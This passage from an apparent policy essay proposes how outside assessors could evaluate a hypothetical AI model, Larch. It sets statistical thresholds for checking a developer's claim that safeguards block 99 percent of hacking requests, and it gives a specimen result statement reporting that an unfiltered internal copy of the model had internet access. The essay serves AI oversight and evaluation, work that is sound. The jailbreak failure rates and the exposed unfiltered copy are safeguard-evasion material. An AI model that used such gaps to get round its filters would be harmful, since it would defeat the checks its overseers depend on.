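The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they already work on AI and cybersecurity for the Defense Department. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from AI developers. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to covered models.

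This would improve accuracy. Suppose a fault in the agency's practice network made Larch look less capable than it was. The people who built the network might blame the model, whereas an assessor with no stake in the network would be more likely to test the network with a human expert and find the fault. The extra step would take time, which matters when early access lasts at most 30 days, but the federation considers the delay manageable because the centres are already under contract.

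It would do less for public trust. The Defense Department funds these centres, and the National Security Agency is part of the same department. The centres would be independent of AI developers but not of the government, so they would not reassure anyone worried about political pressure on the results. Their assessments would presumably also be classified, so the public would have to trust two organisations it cannot check instead of one. The assessors could partly fix this by signing a short public statement of whether they disagreed with the agency's decision.

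### A specimen statement

In *The Drug Facts Box*, Schwartz and Woloshin (2013) propose a standard box that sets out a drug's benefits and harms in numbers, a format that AI evaluators could borrow. They offer it as an alternative to drug advertising, complaining that American consumers see $4 billion worth of it a year and that most of it leaves out data on how well the drugs work.

A similar box for Larch could report on the two claims its developer published about its safeguards. The first is that they stop at least 99 percent of requests for help with hacking, and the evaluators would have to decide in advance what result would confirm it. Four or fewer failures in 1,000 independent requests would show with 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 percent, while sixteen or more would show with the same confidence that it is above 1 percent. Five to fifteen failures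 would neither confirm nor refute the claim.

They would also have to withhold the test requests, especially the ones that got through. Dave and colleagues simulated a market of six AI developers and found that keeping test questions private brought scores closer to users' actual satisfaction on most benchmarks but had the opposite effect on a few. Their simulation is highly simplified, and they offer it as a source of hypotheses.

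Reporting that the engineers' copy runs unfiltered on the internet would invite theft. The evaluators could wait a few weeks before publishing to give the developer time to disconnect it, as security researchers often do with software flaws.

| | **Statement of result: Larch** |
|---|---|
| **Question** | Are two of the developer's published claims true? (a) Larch's safeguards stop at least 99 percent of requests for help with hacking. (b) The same safeguards protect Larch wherever it runs. |
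| **Version tested** | For (a), the public chat product with filter version 3, from 2 to 13 November 2026. For (b), every copy in use inside the company on 9 November. |
| **Evaluator and access** | An outside firm assigned and paid by a common pool. It had ten working days, unlimited queries, staff interviews and the settings of internal copies. The developer could correct factual errors but could not change the findings. |
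| **Threshold, set on 26 October** | For (a), confirmed with 4 or fewer failures in 1,000 requests, false with 16 or more, otherwise not confirmed. For (b), false if any copy runs without the safeguards. |
| **Finding** | (a) Confirmed for requests like those tested. The filter failed twice in 1,000 requests, so the true rate is probably between 0.02 and 0.7 percent. (b) False. The company's engineers use a copy with no filter. It had internet access until the evaluators reported it. |
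| **Not tested** | Whether the engineers' copy is safe to run; whether a determined attacker could find a new jailbreak; whether beginners could use the help they got; versions with a weaker filter; harms other than hacking. |
| **Expiry** | 13 May 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model or filter, or if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. |

Most people will read only the headline, so the evaluators should write the headline too. It can be as short as the explanation in the drug trial: "Larch's public filter stopped 99.8 percent of the hacking requests tested. The company's engineers use Larch without the filter, and nobody tested whether that is safe."
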